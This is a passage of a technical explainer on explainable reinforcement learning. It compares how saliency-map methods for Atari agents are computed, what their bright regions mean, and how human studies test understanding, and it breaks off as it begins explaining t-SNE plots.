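# Do saliency maps and t-SNE plots help people understand deep reinforcement learning agents?

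## Deep reinforcement learning agents and what it means to understand one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it as much reward as possible over time. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network to choose its actions. These agents play video games, steer simulated cars and control robots, often very well. But the network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, and nobody can tell from these weights why the agent took a particular action. Explainable reinforcement learning, or XRL, is the research field that tries to explain why agents act as they do.

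Saliency maps and t-SNE plots are two of the most familiar tools for understanding agents that act on images. A saliency map is a heatmap over the input image that shows how strongly each region affected the network's output. A t-SNE plot shows each situation as a point on a plane, with situations that the network represents similarly placed near each other. Whether these pictures help anyone understand an agent depends partly on how the agent works and partly on what counts as understanding it.

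### From the screen to an action

In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, for example, the player steers a character through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the character can eat them while they are blue. An agent that plays from vision receives only the pixels. In the usual set-up, a preprocessing step shrinks each frame to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the latest four, because a single frame does not show which way a ghost is moving. The network takes this stack as input and outputs one number for each possible joystick action. The game carries out the chosen action and produces new frames, and the cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times before the game ends.

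The stack of frames serves as the *state*, written $s$, and the rule that leads from a state to an action $a$ is the *policy*, written $\pi$. A policy can be deterministic, with one fixed action per state, or it can give each action a probability, $\pi(a|s)$. Training adjusts the policy to raise the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i}$$

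Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With a typical $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. An agent trained this way can therefore learn to pass up a nearby dot to get a blue ghost later.

The *Q-value* of an action, written $Q(s,a)$, is the discounted return the agent would get on average if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and followed its policy afterwards. A value-based agent learns these numbers and acts on them. The best-known design is the deep Q-network, or DQN. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, set out its training step. The network estimates $Q(s,a)$ for a move from its stored experience, and training nudges that estimate towards a target,

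$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which is the reward that the move actually brought plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. (A slightly older copy of the network supplies the second term, which keeps the target from shifting at every step.) After training, the agent simply takes the action with the highest Q-value.

An actor-critic agent has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor outputs a raw score for each action, called a *logit*, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. The critic estimates a single number, the value $V(s)$ of the current state, and training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic's estimate. A3C, an actor-critic design from 2016, appears alongside DQN in much of the research on Atari agents.

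These details matter for explanation because "the network's output" can mean several different numbers, and anyone who maps what affected the output has to choose which one to track. When Ms. Pacman reaches an energy pill, the Q-values of all the actions may rise together while the same action stays highest. A single logit has no meaning on its own, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. In an actor-critic agent, a ghost in the far corner might lower the critic's estimate without affecting the actor's choice.

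### What watching the agent leaves out

Suppose Ms. Pacman reaches a junction with a ghost closing in from the right, and turns left into a corridor full of dots. The network may have responded to the ghost, or it may have responded to the dots and would have turned left with no ghost in sight. It may also have learned a fixed route through this maze and be relying on little more than the character's position. A recording of the game and a high score are equally consistent with all three explanations. The explanations predict different behavior only when the situation changes, for example when a ghost approaches and the dots are already gone.

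Image classifiers have the same weakness. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, describes a classifier that could use a watermark on the photograph to decide the label, though its answers on similar photographs looked fine. Inspecting the weights directly doesn't solve the problem either. Qing and colleagues call it intractable to track and explain each parameter and scale that up to a whole network.

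Explaining an agent is even harder than explaining a classifier. A classifier gets one image, gives one label, and during training gets immediate feedback on that label. For an agent, there is usually no list of correct actions to compare its moves with, and it may get no reward until long after the move that earned it. Each move also changes which images the agent receives next, so part of the reason for a move lies in the future. If the agent waits beside an energy pill, the sensible explanation may be that two ghosts are approaching and will soon be close enough to eat, which the current frames don't show. Bekkemoen criticizes much of the field for borrowing methods from supervised learning, including saliency maps, that explain an action by its immediate context alone.

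The literature has done little to close this gap. Saulières's *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted methods by what they explain and counted 176 works on the policy as a whole, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions. Saulières attributes this imbalance to the influence of research on classifiers, where explaining one decision or the whole model covers nearly everything that needs explaining.

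### Local and global, faithful and understood

A *local* explanation accounts for one decision in one situation, while a *global* explanation describes how the agent behaves across many situations. A saliency map is local because it covers one stack of frames and one output. A t-SNE plot of thousands of states is an attempt at a global explanation, as is a strategy summary, a short set of clips chosen to show how the agent behaves in important situations. Local explanations are hard to combine into a global one. To learn an agent's strategy from saliency maps, a person would have to look through hundreds of them and work out the pattern alone.

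*Faithfulness*, which many papers call fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually drives the agent's output. The term has a weaker and a stronger sense. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) defines fidelity by how faithful the explanation is to the model's prediction, while *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) requires the explanation to match the actual rationale behind the decision. A small decision tree that copies every move of a neural network would meet the first definition but could fail the second, since it may reach the same moves by a different route. The stronger sense is the relevant one for saliency maps, because people look at them to find out what the network relied on.

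A picture can be faithful to a network without a person understanding the network, and the reverse is also possible. The agents in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* illustrate this clearly. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained DQN agents on Ms. Pacman with four reward functions: one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one that penalised every moment alive, so that the agent learned to lose lives quickly.

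A perfectly faithful saliency map of the life-losing agent at the junction might highlight the nearest ghost, which drives the agent's decision because the agent is heading for it. A viewer who knows the game will probably conclude that the agent has noticed a danger and is about to flee. The viewer's mental model, their account of how the agent works, would then be wrong even though the map is accurate. Something like this may have happened in the study, where participants who saw saliency maps of the life-losing agent most often took it for a dot-eater. Towers and colleagues suggest that a map can work only if the features a person associates with an outcome are the ones the network uses for it. However, they did not measure how faithful their maps were, so unfaithful maps could also have contributed.

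Suppose the surviving agent's map were replaced by the output of a crude program that paints the nearest ghost red without consulting the network. A viewer would predict that the agent turns away, and would often be correct, since an agent trained to survive usually avoids ghosts. The picture contains no information about the network, so the viewer's success comes from knowing the game. Those predictions would fail when the agent does something odd, which is when an explanation is most needed. Milani and colleagues give a related warning about methods that learn from human examples to produce written reasons for an agent's moves. Plausible reasons with no basis in the agent's decision process may raise trust without justifying it.

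### How researchers test understanding

To find out whether a picture helps people understand an agent, researchers have to measure understanding with a task, but definitions of understanding differ. One definition that Qing and colleagues cite equates explainability with how consistently a person can predict the model's result. Bekkemoen's broader definition includes knowing the system's strengths and weaknesses and how it will behave in new situations. Experiments with people have used five main tasks.

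In a matching task, participants see a saliency map and pick the game situation it belongs to, or see a situation and pick its map. Success shows that they can recognise which objects the map marks, but they could do this from shapes and positions alone, without knowing why the agent acted.

In action prediction tasks, participants see a state, with or without an explanation, and say what the agent will do next. One advantage, according to Gyevnar and Towers (2025) in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, is that answers are easy to check against the agent's actual choice. They also list drawbacks. The action may be easy to guess, as in a corridor of the Ms. Pacman maze, where only two directions lead anywhere. The explanation cannot mention the action without giving the answer away, which rules out some useful explanations. And one action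 out of thousands reveals little about a long plan. In a variant of the task, participants say which change to the scene would make the agent act differently. This variant is closer to what a saliency map is for, because participants can answer only if they know what the decision depends on.

**Describing the strategy.** Participants write down how they think the agent works, and researchers score the text. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) used similar mental-model scores to compare how well 124 non-experts, divided among four explanation conditions, understood an agent in a simple real-time strategy game. Free description can reveal misconceptions that no multiple-choice question would have included, but the result depends on the scoring scheme and on how much participants care to write.

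**Choosing the better agent.** Participants compare two agents and pick the one they think plays better or would rather rely on, which resembles the real decision of which system to deploy. Researchers check these choices against the agents' scores or the rewards used in training. People can often choose correctly just by watching clips of the play, so the task needs a comparison group that sees the same clips without the saliency maps.

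In **goal identification**, participants see a state and an explanation, and say which of several rewards the agent was trained to pursue. With the four goals in Ms. Pacman, guessing gives 25% accuracy. Towers and colleagues argue for this task because training optimises reward over a whole episode, so a test of only the next action misses the agent's goal. The task requires a separately trained agent for every goal, and its difficulty depends on how much the goals overlap, since an agent trained to eat dots also has to survive. It is also a severe test for a saliency map, which depicts one decision. A poor score is good evidence that the map does not convey the agent's goal, but much weaker evidence that the map is useless for understanding the decision it depicts.

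Each of these tasks can have a right answer, which matters most to Gyevnar and Towers. They separate objective measures, based on what people can do with an explanation, from subjective ones, such as ratings of confidence, satisfaction or understanding. Their central term is *actionability*, an explanation's ability to affect human behaviour. They say researchers who do involve people commonly rely on self-reports and then declare the explanation a success, although ratings measure only what users think of it. Ratings may also depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them.

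The objection applies strongly to saliency maps, because a bright patch on a ghost looks like an explanation whether or not it is one. A viewer who draws the wrong conclusion from it has no way of noticing and will report having understood. Gyevnar and Towers would still keep the ratings alongside the objective scores, because a person who is confidently wrong about an agent may be worse off than one who saw no explanation. They also recommend that every study include a condition with no explanation. Without it, 60% correct on action prediction could mean either that the map helped or that the agent was easy to predict.

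Terminology is not settled. Xiong and colleagues call any evaluation with human participants "subjective", including action prediction, and reserve "objective" for properties that a computer can measure without people, such as fidelity. They prefer objective evaluation because people tend to favour simple and persuasive explanations, and because results vary with the testers' skill. However, a fidelity score cannot show whether anyone reads a saliency map correctly, and a prediction test cannot show whether the map is faithful.

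### How often researchers test with people

Most papers on explainable reinforcement learning do not include user studies. Towers and colleagues report that only 16 of the 74 papers (22%) covered by the expanded 2024 journal version of Milani and colleagues' survey included one. In a newer and larger count, which includes papers up to 2024, Saulières found that 55 of 238 works (23%) evaluated their method with a user study. The two samples overlap, however, because Saulières drew papers from earlier surveys, including Milani's. Saulières also gives the same figure, 55 of 238, for works that compare their method with another one, which may be a coincidence or a slip.

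Explainable AI as a whole appears to do far worse. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) estimates that 0.7% of papers in the field include evidence from a human evaluation. It searched titles and abstracts for keywords, then checked the 237 papers that mentioned human testing and found such evidence in 54% of them. This search would miss a paper that mentions its user study only in the body, so the 0.7% is probably too low and is not directly comparable to the 22%.

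Bekkemoen reviewed 189 studies of explainable reinforcement learning and found so little standardisation among the user studies that it was difficult to compare methods. Saliency maps in general have been tested with people more often. The systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers 68 user studies from 52 publications, nearly all of them experiments. Far fewer experiments have shown people a saliency map for a reinforcement learning agent and measured what they learned from it.

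## How saliency maps of an agent are computed

A saliency map scores each part of a frame by its influence on the network's output. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods for computing these scores into three families. Gradient methods use calculus to find how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Perturbation methods alter part of the frame, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. Relevance propagation divides the output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

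The methods also compute saliency for different outputs, so the same ghost in the same frame of Ms. Pacman can be bright on one map and blank on another even when both maps are computed correctly.

### Gradient maps

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made early saliency maps of Atari agents to illustrate a new network design. Their dueling network is a DQN that splits the Q-value into two parts. One branch estimates the state value $V(s)$. The other estimates the *advantage* of each action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much better or worse that action is than the agent's usual behaviour in the same state. Each branch gets its own map:

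$$|\nabla_s V(s)| \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\nabla_s A(s, a^*)|,$$

where $a^*$ is the action with the highest advantage. The symbol $\nabla_s$ stands for the gradient, which many papers call the Jacobian. It holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets brighter. If a pixel's gradient is 3, brightening it by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. The absolute value then removes the sign, so a pixel scores highly whether brightening it would raise the output or lower it.

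Gradient maps take very little computation, because one forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the scores for every pixel. Wang and colleagues took the technique from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), which introduced it for image classifiers.

In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and also the score display. The advantage map was almost blank on an open road and lit up when a car was directly ahead. This is expected, because steering hardly affects the return unless there is something to hit.

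An ordinary DQN outputs only Q-values, which combine state value and advantage in very unequal amounts. For an agent trained on Seaquest, Wang and colleagues report an average state value of about 15 and an average gap of about 0.04 between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions. A saliency map of a Q-value can therefore easily show what makes the situation good or bad, but almost nothing about why the agent preferred one action to the next best.

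A gradient map is also accurate only for frames very close to the current one, because it is a straight-line approximation of the Q-value. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li et al., 2018) gives this approximation as $Q(s,a) \approx w^T s + b$, where the weights $w$ are the pixel scores. If the network detects a ghost so clearly that dimming it slightly doesn't change the Q-value, the gradient there is close to zero, even if deleting the ghost would change the Q-value a lot.

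The maps are also hard to read. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) found that gradient maps of their agents were generally poor. They point out that changing a frame in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an image unlike anything in the game, so the map shows how sensitive the network is to changes that have no physical meaning. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the gradients over many copies of the frame, each with random noise added.

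Gradient maps are still used, but not always for people to look at. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the gradient of a Q-value, keeps only the highest-ranked pixels and uses the masked frames to help train the agent's vision.

### Blurring one region at a time

Greydanus and colleagues replaced the gradient with a change that a viewer can picture. Their method blurs a small region of the frame and measures how far the network's output moves. The altered frame is

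$$I' = (1 - M) \odot I + M \odot B.$$

Here $I$ is the current frame, $B$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is a round spot centred on position $(i,j)$, with values near 1 in the middle that fade to 0 over several pixels. The result is the original frame with one blurred spot. If that spot covers the ball in Pong, the ball's pixels spread out and the network gets less precise information about the ball's position.

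Their agents were of the actor-critic type, so the method produces two maps. The policy map compares the logits before and after the blur, and the value map does the same for the critic's estimate:

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2 \qquad S_V(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(I) - V(I')\right)^2$$

The vector $\pi_u$ contains the logits of all the actions, and $I'$ is the smudged input. The policy score is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits. Greydanus and colleagues draw the policy map in blue and the value map in red over the game screen.

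Each position needs its own run of the network. To save time, Greydanus and colleagues scored only every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 frame, which takes 256 runs instead of 6,400, and then enlarged the coarse map to fit the screen. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, timed the method on a single graphics card. One map took about 23 seconds with blurred circles of radius 1, 5.8 seconds with radius 2 and 0.3 seconds with radius 10. At 5.8 seconds per frame, a 2,000-frame episode would take more than three hours. Larger circles are faster but cannot separate a ghost from the dots beside it.

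Blurring a patch of uniform colour leaves it unchanged, so the middle of a large plain object scores zero however important the object is. The method also alters only the current frame. Greydanus and colleagues' agents had a memory that carried information from earlier frames, and information such as the ball's speed may be stored only there. To examine the memory, they shrank its vector by 1% and measured the effect on the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary, since any disturbance might have its largest effect at that moment.

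The choice of logits has a less obvious consequence. Suppose that an agent has three actions, with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and that blurring a ghost changes them to 1.4, 1.3 and 0.5. The changes are −0.6, +0.3 and 0, so the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.36 + 0.09 + 0) = 0.225.$$

The first action's probability falls from 63% to 43%, so the ghost clearly affects the agent's preference. If blurring another region raised every logit by exactly 1, to 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5, the score would be $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5$, nearly seven times the ghost's score. But adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the three probabilities, so the brightest region on the map would have no influence on what the agent does.

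Greydanus and colleagues could have avoided this problem by comparing probabilities. They chose logits because the maps looked sharper, which makes them easier to read but not necessarily more faithful to how the agent works. How often the logits of a real actor-critic agent shift together would have to be measured. The problem is likely to be worse when researchers apply the same formula to a DQN's Q-values, which tend to rise together when the agent's prospects improve.

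Huber, Limmer and André tried a version that keeps the blur but scores only the change in the chosen action's Q-value. In a randomisation test, this made the maps depend much more on the network's last layer. The score still includes shifts common to all actions, because if blurring a region raises every Q-value by 1, the chosen action's Q-value also changes by 1.

### Masking whole objects

People describe a game in terms of ghosts and dots, not pixels. Iyer and colleagues therefore score objects, an approach that also appears in a companion paper, Li, Sycara and Iyer's *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A program first finds the objects by template matching: it slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and records where the match is close. It then paints over one object at a time with the background colour and runs the network on the result. The object's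 score is

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a),$$

where $a$ is the action the agent chose and $s_o$ is the frame without the object.

Unlike the blur score, $w$ can be negative. Iyer and colleagues call an object "good" if removing it lowers the estimate (positive $w$) and "bad" if removing it raises the estimate (negative $w$). They say the method takes $2k$ forward passes for $k$ objects, but $k+1$ are enough because $Q(s,a)$ is the same for every object.

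An object is called "good" or "bad" according to whether it raises or lowers the Q-value of the chosen action, but a viewer can easily misread the label as showing whether the object made the agent more or less likely to choose that action. For example, suppose Ms. Pacman is at a junction with a ghost on the right, and the Q-values are 5 for left and 1 for right. With the ghost painted over, they become 6 for left and 7 for right, because the right-hand corridor has more dots. The ghost's score for the chosen action is $5 - 6 = -1$, which makes it a bad object, even though it is the reason the agent goes left.

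Removing one object at a time can also miss effects that objects have together. If two ghosts block the same corridor, painting over either one leaves the corridor blocked, so both may score zero. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, handle this case with Shapley values, a method from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes when added to the scene, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added. Suppose the Q-value is 10 with no ghost, 4 with one and still 4 with both. The first ghost added lowers the Q-value by 6 and the second doesn't change it, so each gets a Shapley value of −3. However, the exact calculation needs the output for every subset of features, which means 1,024 subsets for 10 objects and far too many to compute for the pixels of a frame.

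The object map also needs someone to supply the templates, so it cannot show that the agent relies on something nobody listed, such as a flicker at the edge of the screen.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the network's output among the input pixels without altering the frame. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to a DQN with three convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by two fully connected layers, which combine those patterns into Q-values.

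The calculation starts with a forward pass that stores the activity of every neuron. The chosen action's Q-value then becomes the *relevance* of its output neuron. The calculation moves backwards through the network from there, and each neuron $k$ distributes all of its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons $j$ that feed into it. The relevance scores within each layer, including the input pixels, therefore add up to the original Q-value.

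The versions of LRP differ in how a neuron divides its relevance. The $z^+$ rule does so in proportion to the positive contributions:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z^+_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z^+_{j'k}} R_k, \qquad z^+_{jk} = \max(0,\, w_{jk} x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the activity of the lower neuron and $w_{jk}$ the weight of its connection. Take a neuron with relevance 6 and three inputs that contribute 3, 1 and −2. The rule ignores the negative input and gives the other two 4.5 and 1.5. Under the argmax rule, which Huber, Weitz and colleagues added, the largest contributor takes everything, so the shares are 6, 0 and 0.

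They combine the two rules, passing relevance through the fully connected layers with the $z^+$ rule, through the convolutional layers with the argmax rule, and from the first convolutional layer to the pixels with the $z^+$ rule again. Using the argmax rule for the last step too would have left only a few scattered dots.

On a frame of Pacman, the $z^+$ rule alone highlighted nearly every object in the maze, while combining it with the argmax rule produced a map concentrated on the area around the player. Huber, Weitz and colleagues prefer the second map because it shows what influenced the decision most. But it is sharper partly because the argmax rule drops all but the largest contribution. If two inputs contribute 3.0 and 2.9, the second gets nothing, and a viewer can't tell whether the first mattered much more or only slightly more. They acknowledge that the fuller map might be more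 useful to a developer.

Like a gradient map, LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, and Beylier and colleagues chose it as their main method because its maps are usually sharper. Both need access to the network's weights, whereas perturbation methods need only its inputs and outputs. If a patch has a relevance of 2, the chosen rule attributed 2 points of the Q-value to it, but deleting the patch may change the Q-value by much more or much less.

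Huber, Weitz and colleagues report that, in randomisation tests, their maps did not sufficiently reflect the fully connected layers. The maps are therefore not specific to one action, and a map for "left" may look much like a map for "right" in the same frame.

Beylier and colleagues use LRP to summarise an agent's behaviour over many frames. They add up the relevance of the pixels that belong to one object, such as the ball or the paddle in Pong, and average the totals over 50 labelled frames. They can compare each object's average between agents or follow it through training, but it no longer explains any single decision.

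### SARFA and the chosen action

Chess shows more clearly than Atari why a change in the Q-value is a poor explanation of an agent's choice. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) discusses a position in which the chess engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's queen and rook. The white queen plays no part in this move, but removing it from the board makes White's prospects far worse whatever White plays, so both the blur score and the object score mark it as important. Puri, Verma and colleagues also consider one of the black pawns irrelevant to the move, but removing it would make a different bishop move more attractive, which alters the policy as a whole.

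Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), is meant to give both pieces a low score. It perturbs one feature at a time, by removing a chess piece or blurring a spot on an Atari screen, then combines two measurements of the result.

*Specificity* is the fall in the chosen action's relative standing. A softmax over the Q-values turns them into proportions,

$$p = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = p - p',$$

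where $\hat a$ is the chosen action and $p'$ is its proportion in the perturbed state $s'$. If every Q-value drops by the same amount, as it roughly does when the white queen disappears, $\Delta p$ is zero.

*Relevance* concerns the other actions. SARFA leaves out $\hat a$, applies a softmax to the remaining Q-values and calls the result $P_{\text{rem}}$. It compares these proportions before and after the perturbation using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is 0 when they are identical. Then

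$$D_{KL} = D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(s',\cdot)\,\|\,P_{\text{rem}}(s,\cdot)\big), \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

$K$ is 1 if the perturbation leaves the relative standing of the other actions unchanged, and approaches 0 as their relative standing changes more. The final score $S$ is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, which is low whenever either number is low.

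The earlier example shows how this works in practice. When every logit rises by 1, no proportion changes. So $\Delta p = 0$, $D_{KL} = 0$ and $K = 1$, and the score is

$$S = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0}{1 + 0} = 0.$$

The strongest region in the blur map disappears. When the logits change from 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 to 1.4, 1.3 and 0.5, $\Delta p$ is 0.196 and $D_{KL}$ is only 0.01, so the score is 0.33. The ghost at the junction, which the object map marked only as bad, scores 0.83.

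In a third case, which is less favourable to SARFA, a perturbation raises the third logit from 0.5 to 3.0 and leaves the first two unchanged. The table compares the three perturbation scores, using the logits wherever the formula requires Q-values.

| Logits after the change (before: 2.0, 1.0, 0.5) | Probability of first action | Blur score | Object score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, 1.3, 0.5 | 63% → 43% | 0.225 | +0.6 | 0.33 |
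| 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 | 63% → 63% | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2.0, 1.0, 3.0 | 63% → 24% | 3.125 | 0 | 0.48 |

The last row is like the black pawn example, because the perturbation only makes an alternative better. The score should be low by Puri and colleagues' description, but it is the highest in the SARFA column. $D_{KL}$ is 0.55, so $K$ is 0.65, which lowers the score only to 0.48 from the 0.55 it would be if $K$ were 1. The relevance term has a strong effect only when the relative probabilities of the other actions change greatly.

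A low score would also be debatable. If the third action is "down" and the perturbed region contains a ghost that blocks the way down, the ghost is a good explanation of why the agent didn't go down. Puri and colleagues' criterion favours reasons for the chosen move over reasons against the other moves, but a person trying to understand a decision may want both.

With DQN agents, the softmax can also make the SARFA score low for a perturbation that changes the agent's action. A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, however small the lead. With a gap like the one in Seaquest, a perturbation might change two Q-values from 15.04 and 15.00 to 15.00 and 15.04. The agent would then switch to the other action, but $\Delta p$ would be only 0.02 and the SARFA score about 0.04.

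Two versions of the formula are in print. The appendix to Huber, Limmer and André's benchmark gives $K$ as the divergence itself, which would reverse the term's effect. This may just be a notation error.

SARFA takes about as long as any other perturbation method, since nearly all the time goes into running the network. Huber, Limmer and André measured 6.1 seconds per map with blurred circles of radius 2. SARFA doesn't need access to the network's weights, so it also works on Stockfish. Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps helped chess players solve puzzles.

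### Attention built into the network

All the methods so far analyse a finished agent from outside. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, instead built an agent whose normal operation produces a map. Its vision layers turn the frame into a grid and compute two vectors for every cell: a key, which serves as a label, and a value, which holds the content. The part of the network that chooses actions sends out a query vector $q$. The network compares the query with each key $K_{ij}$ and turns the results into weights that add up to 1 over the grid:

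$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q \cdot K_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(q \cdot K_{i'j'})}, \qquad \text{answer} = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} V_{ij}$$

The part of the agent that chooses actions receives only these weighted sums of the values $V_{ij}$, so cells with weights near zero contribute almost nothing. The weights $A_{ij}$ are themselves the saliency map, so producing it takes no extra computation. The agent used four such queries at each step. Using attention did not reduce performance. Across 57 Atari games, the agent's median score was 407% of the human level, against 285% for a comparable network without attention.

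An attention map can mark an empty part of the screen, which a map made by blurring would miss because blurring an empty area doesn't change the image. In Space Invaders, Mott and colleagues saw the agent attend to empty spots on either side of its ship, and the ship dodged when a bullet crossed one of them.

The weights show where the network read information but not how it used that information. Each cell also corresponds only roughly to a patch of the screen, because the vision layers mix in information from neighbouring areas and earlier frames. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making". The method also doesn't work on an agent that was trained without it.

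### What a bright region means

The maps look alike on the screen, but a bright region has a different meaning on each of them.

| Map | Output it tracks | Meaning of a bright region | Extra computation per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (Wang and colleagues) | State value, or advantage of the best action | A tiny change in these pixels would change the output | One backward pass |
| Blur (Greydanus and colleagues) | All logits, or the critic's value | Blurring this spot moves the output, up or down | 256 forward passes |
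| Object (Iyer and colleagues) | Q-value of the chosen action | Hiding this object lowers the estimate (good) or raises it (bad) | One forward pass per object |
| Relevance propagation (Huber, Weitz and colleagues) | Q-value of the chosen action | The largest positive contributions to the estimate trace back to here | One backward pass |
| SARFA (Puri and colleagues) | Standing of the chosen action among all actions | Altering this feature weakens the preference for the chosen action | One forward pass per feature |
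| Attention (Mott and colleagues) | None; the map is a step in the network's own calculation | The network read information from here | None |

Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour (which action it takes), its predictions (such as its estimate of future reward) and its outcomes (the reward it actually collects). They argue that earlier work with Shapley values often confused the three. In these terms, the blur map of the policy and SARFA are about behaviour, while the object map, relevance propagation and any map of the critic are about predictions.

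None of the six maps measures outcomes, although the object map may seem to. Painting over a ghost for one frame shows how the network's estimate changes, not how an agent that could never see ghosts would fare. Such an agent would probably keep running into them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) similarly argues that Shapley values applied to a value function explain the function's predictions, not the agent's performance.

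How a viewer interprets a highlighted score display is a good test of whether they have kept these meanings apart. Huber, Limmer and André noticed that every perturbation method they tried regularly highlighted the score, except SARFA, which never did in the maps they inspected. The score is a strong indicator of how the game is going, and therefore of the state's value. A viewer who concludes from the highlighting that the agent chooses its moves by reading the score has probably mistaken a map of what affects the agent's predictions for a map of what affects its behaviour.

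### What the maps leave out

Even a perfectly accurate map shows only where an influence is, not why it matters. A highlighted ghost may be a threat, food, or a landmark that the network uses to locate the agent in the maze. The object map's sign narrows this down a little by separating objects that raise the estimate from those that lower it. The viewer has to infer the rest and can get it wrong, as the example of the life-losing agent showed.

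The maps also don't show what the agent expects to happen later. A Q-value combines all the future reward the agent predicts into one number. An estimate of 10 might stand for one blue ghost that the agent will catch in a few steps or for a long row of dots. Saliency methods can divide that number among places in the current frame but not among future events, because the network doesn't output those events separately.

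Finally, a viewer can't tell from a map what the agent would do in a different scene. Perturbation methods run the network on hundreds of altered frames and could record the top action for each, but the score keeps only the size of the change. As a result, no brightness threshold separates the regions that would change the decision from those that wouldn't. In the worked example, perturbing the ghost gives a SARFA score of 0.33 but doesn't alter the most likely action, since 1.4 is still higher than 1.3. In the Seaquest-like case, a score of only 0.04 goes with a switch to another action.

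Blurring and masking also only remove things from a frame, so they cannot show how the agent would respond to a second ghost, or that it chose a corridor because the corridor was empty. Puri and colleagues list this among SARFA's limits and suggest adding pieces to the board as well as removing them. They also warn that a perturbation can create a situation the rules forbid, such as a game of Pong without a paddle. The network will still produce an output, but it wasn't trained on such frames, so the output may not be sensible.

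## t-SNE plots of an agent's states: how they are made and who can read them

Each point in a t-SNE plot stands for one moment of play, and its position depends on the activity inside the network at that moment. Unlike a saliency map, the plot does not show the pixels. Van der Maaten and Hinton's *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008) presented t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding) as a general method for drawing complicated data. The team that introduced the DQN applied it to their Atari agent in 2015, and similar plots have been common in deep reinforcement learning research since then.

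### From activations to points on a plane

As the agent plays, a program saves the activity of the network's last hidden layer, the one just before the output, for every frame. In a standard DQN this layer has 512 neurons, so each state becomes a list of 512 numbers. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, recorded 120,000 states per game. They first shortened each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then ran t-SNE.

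The algorithm turns distances between these lists into probabilities. If $x_i$ is the list for state $i$, then

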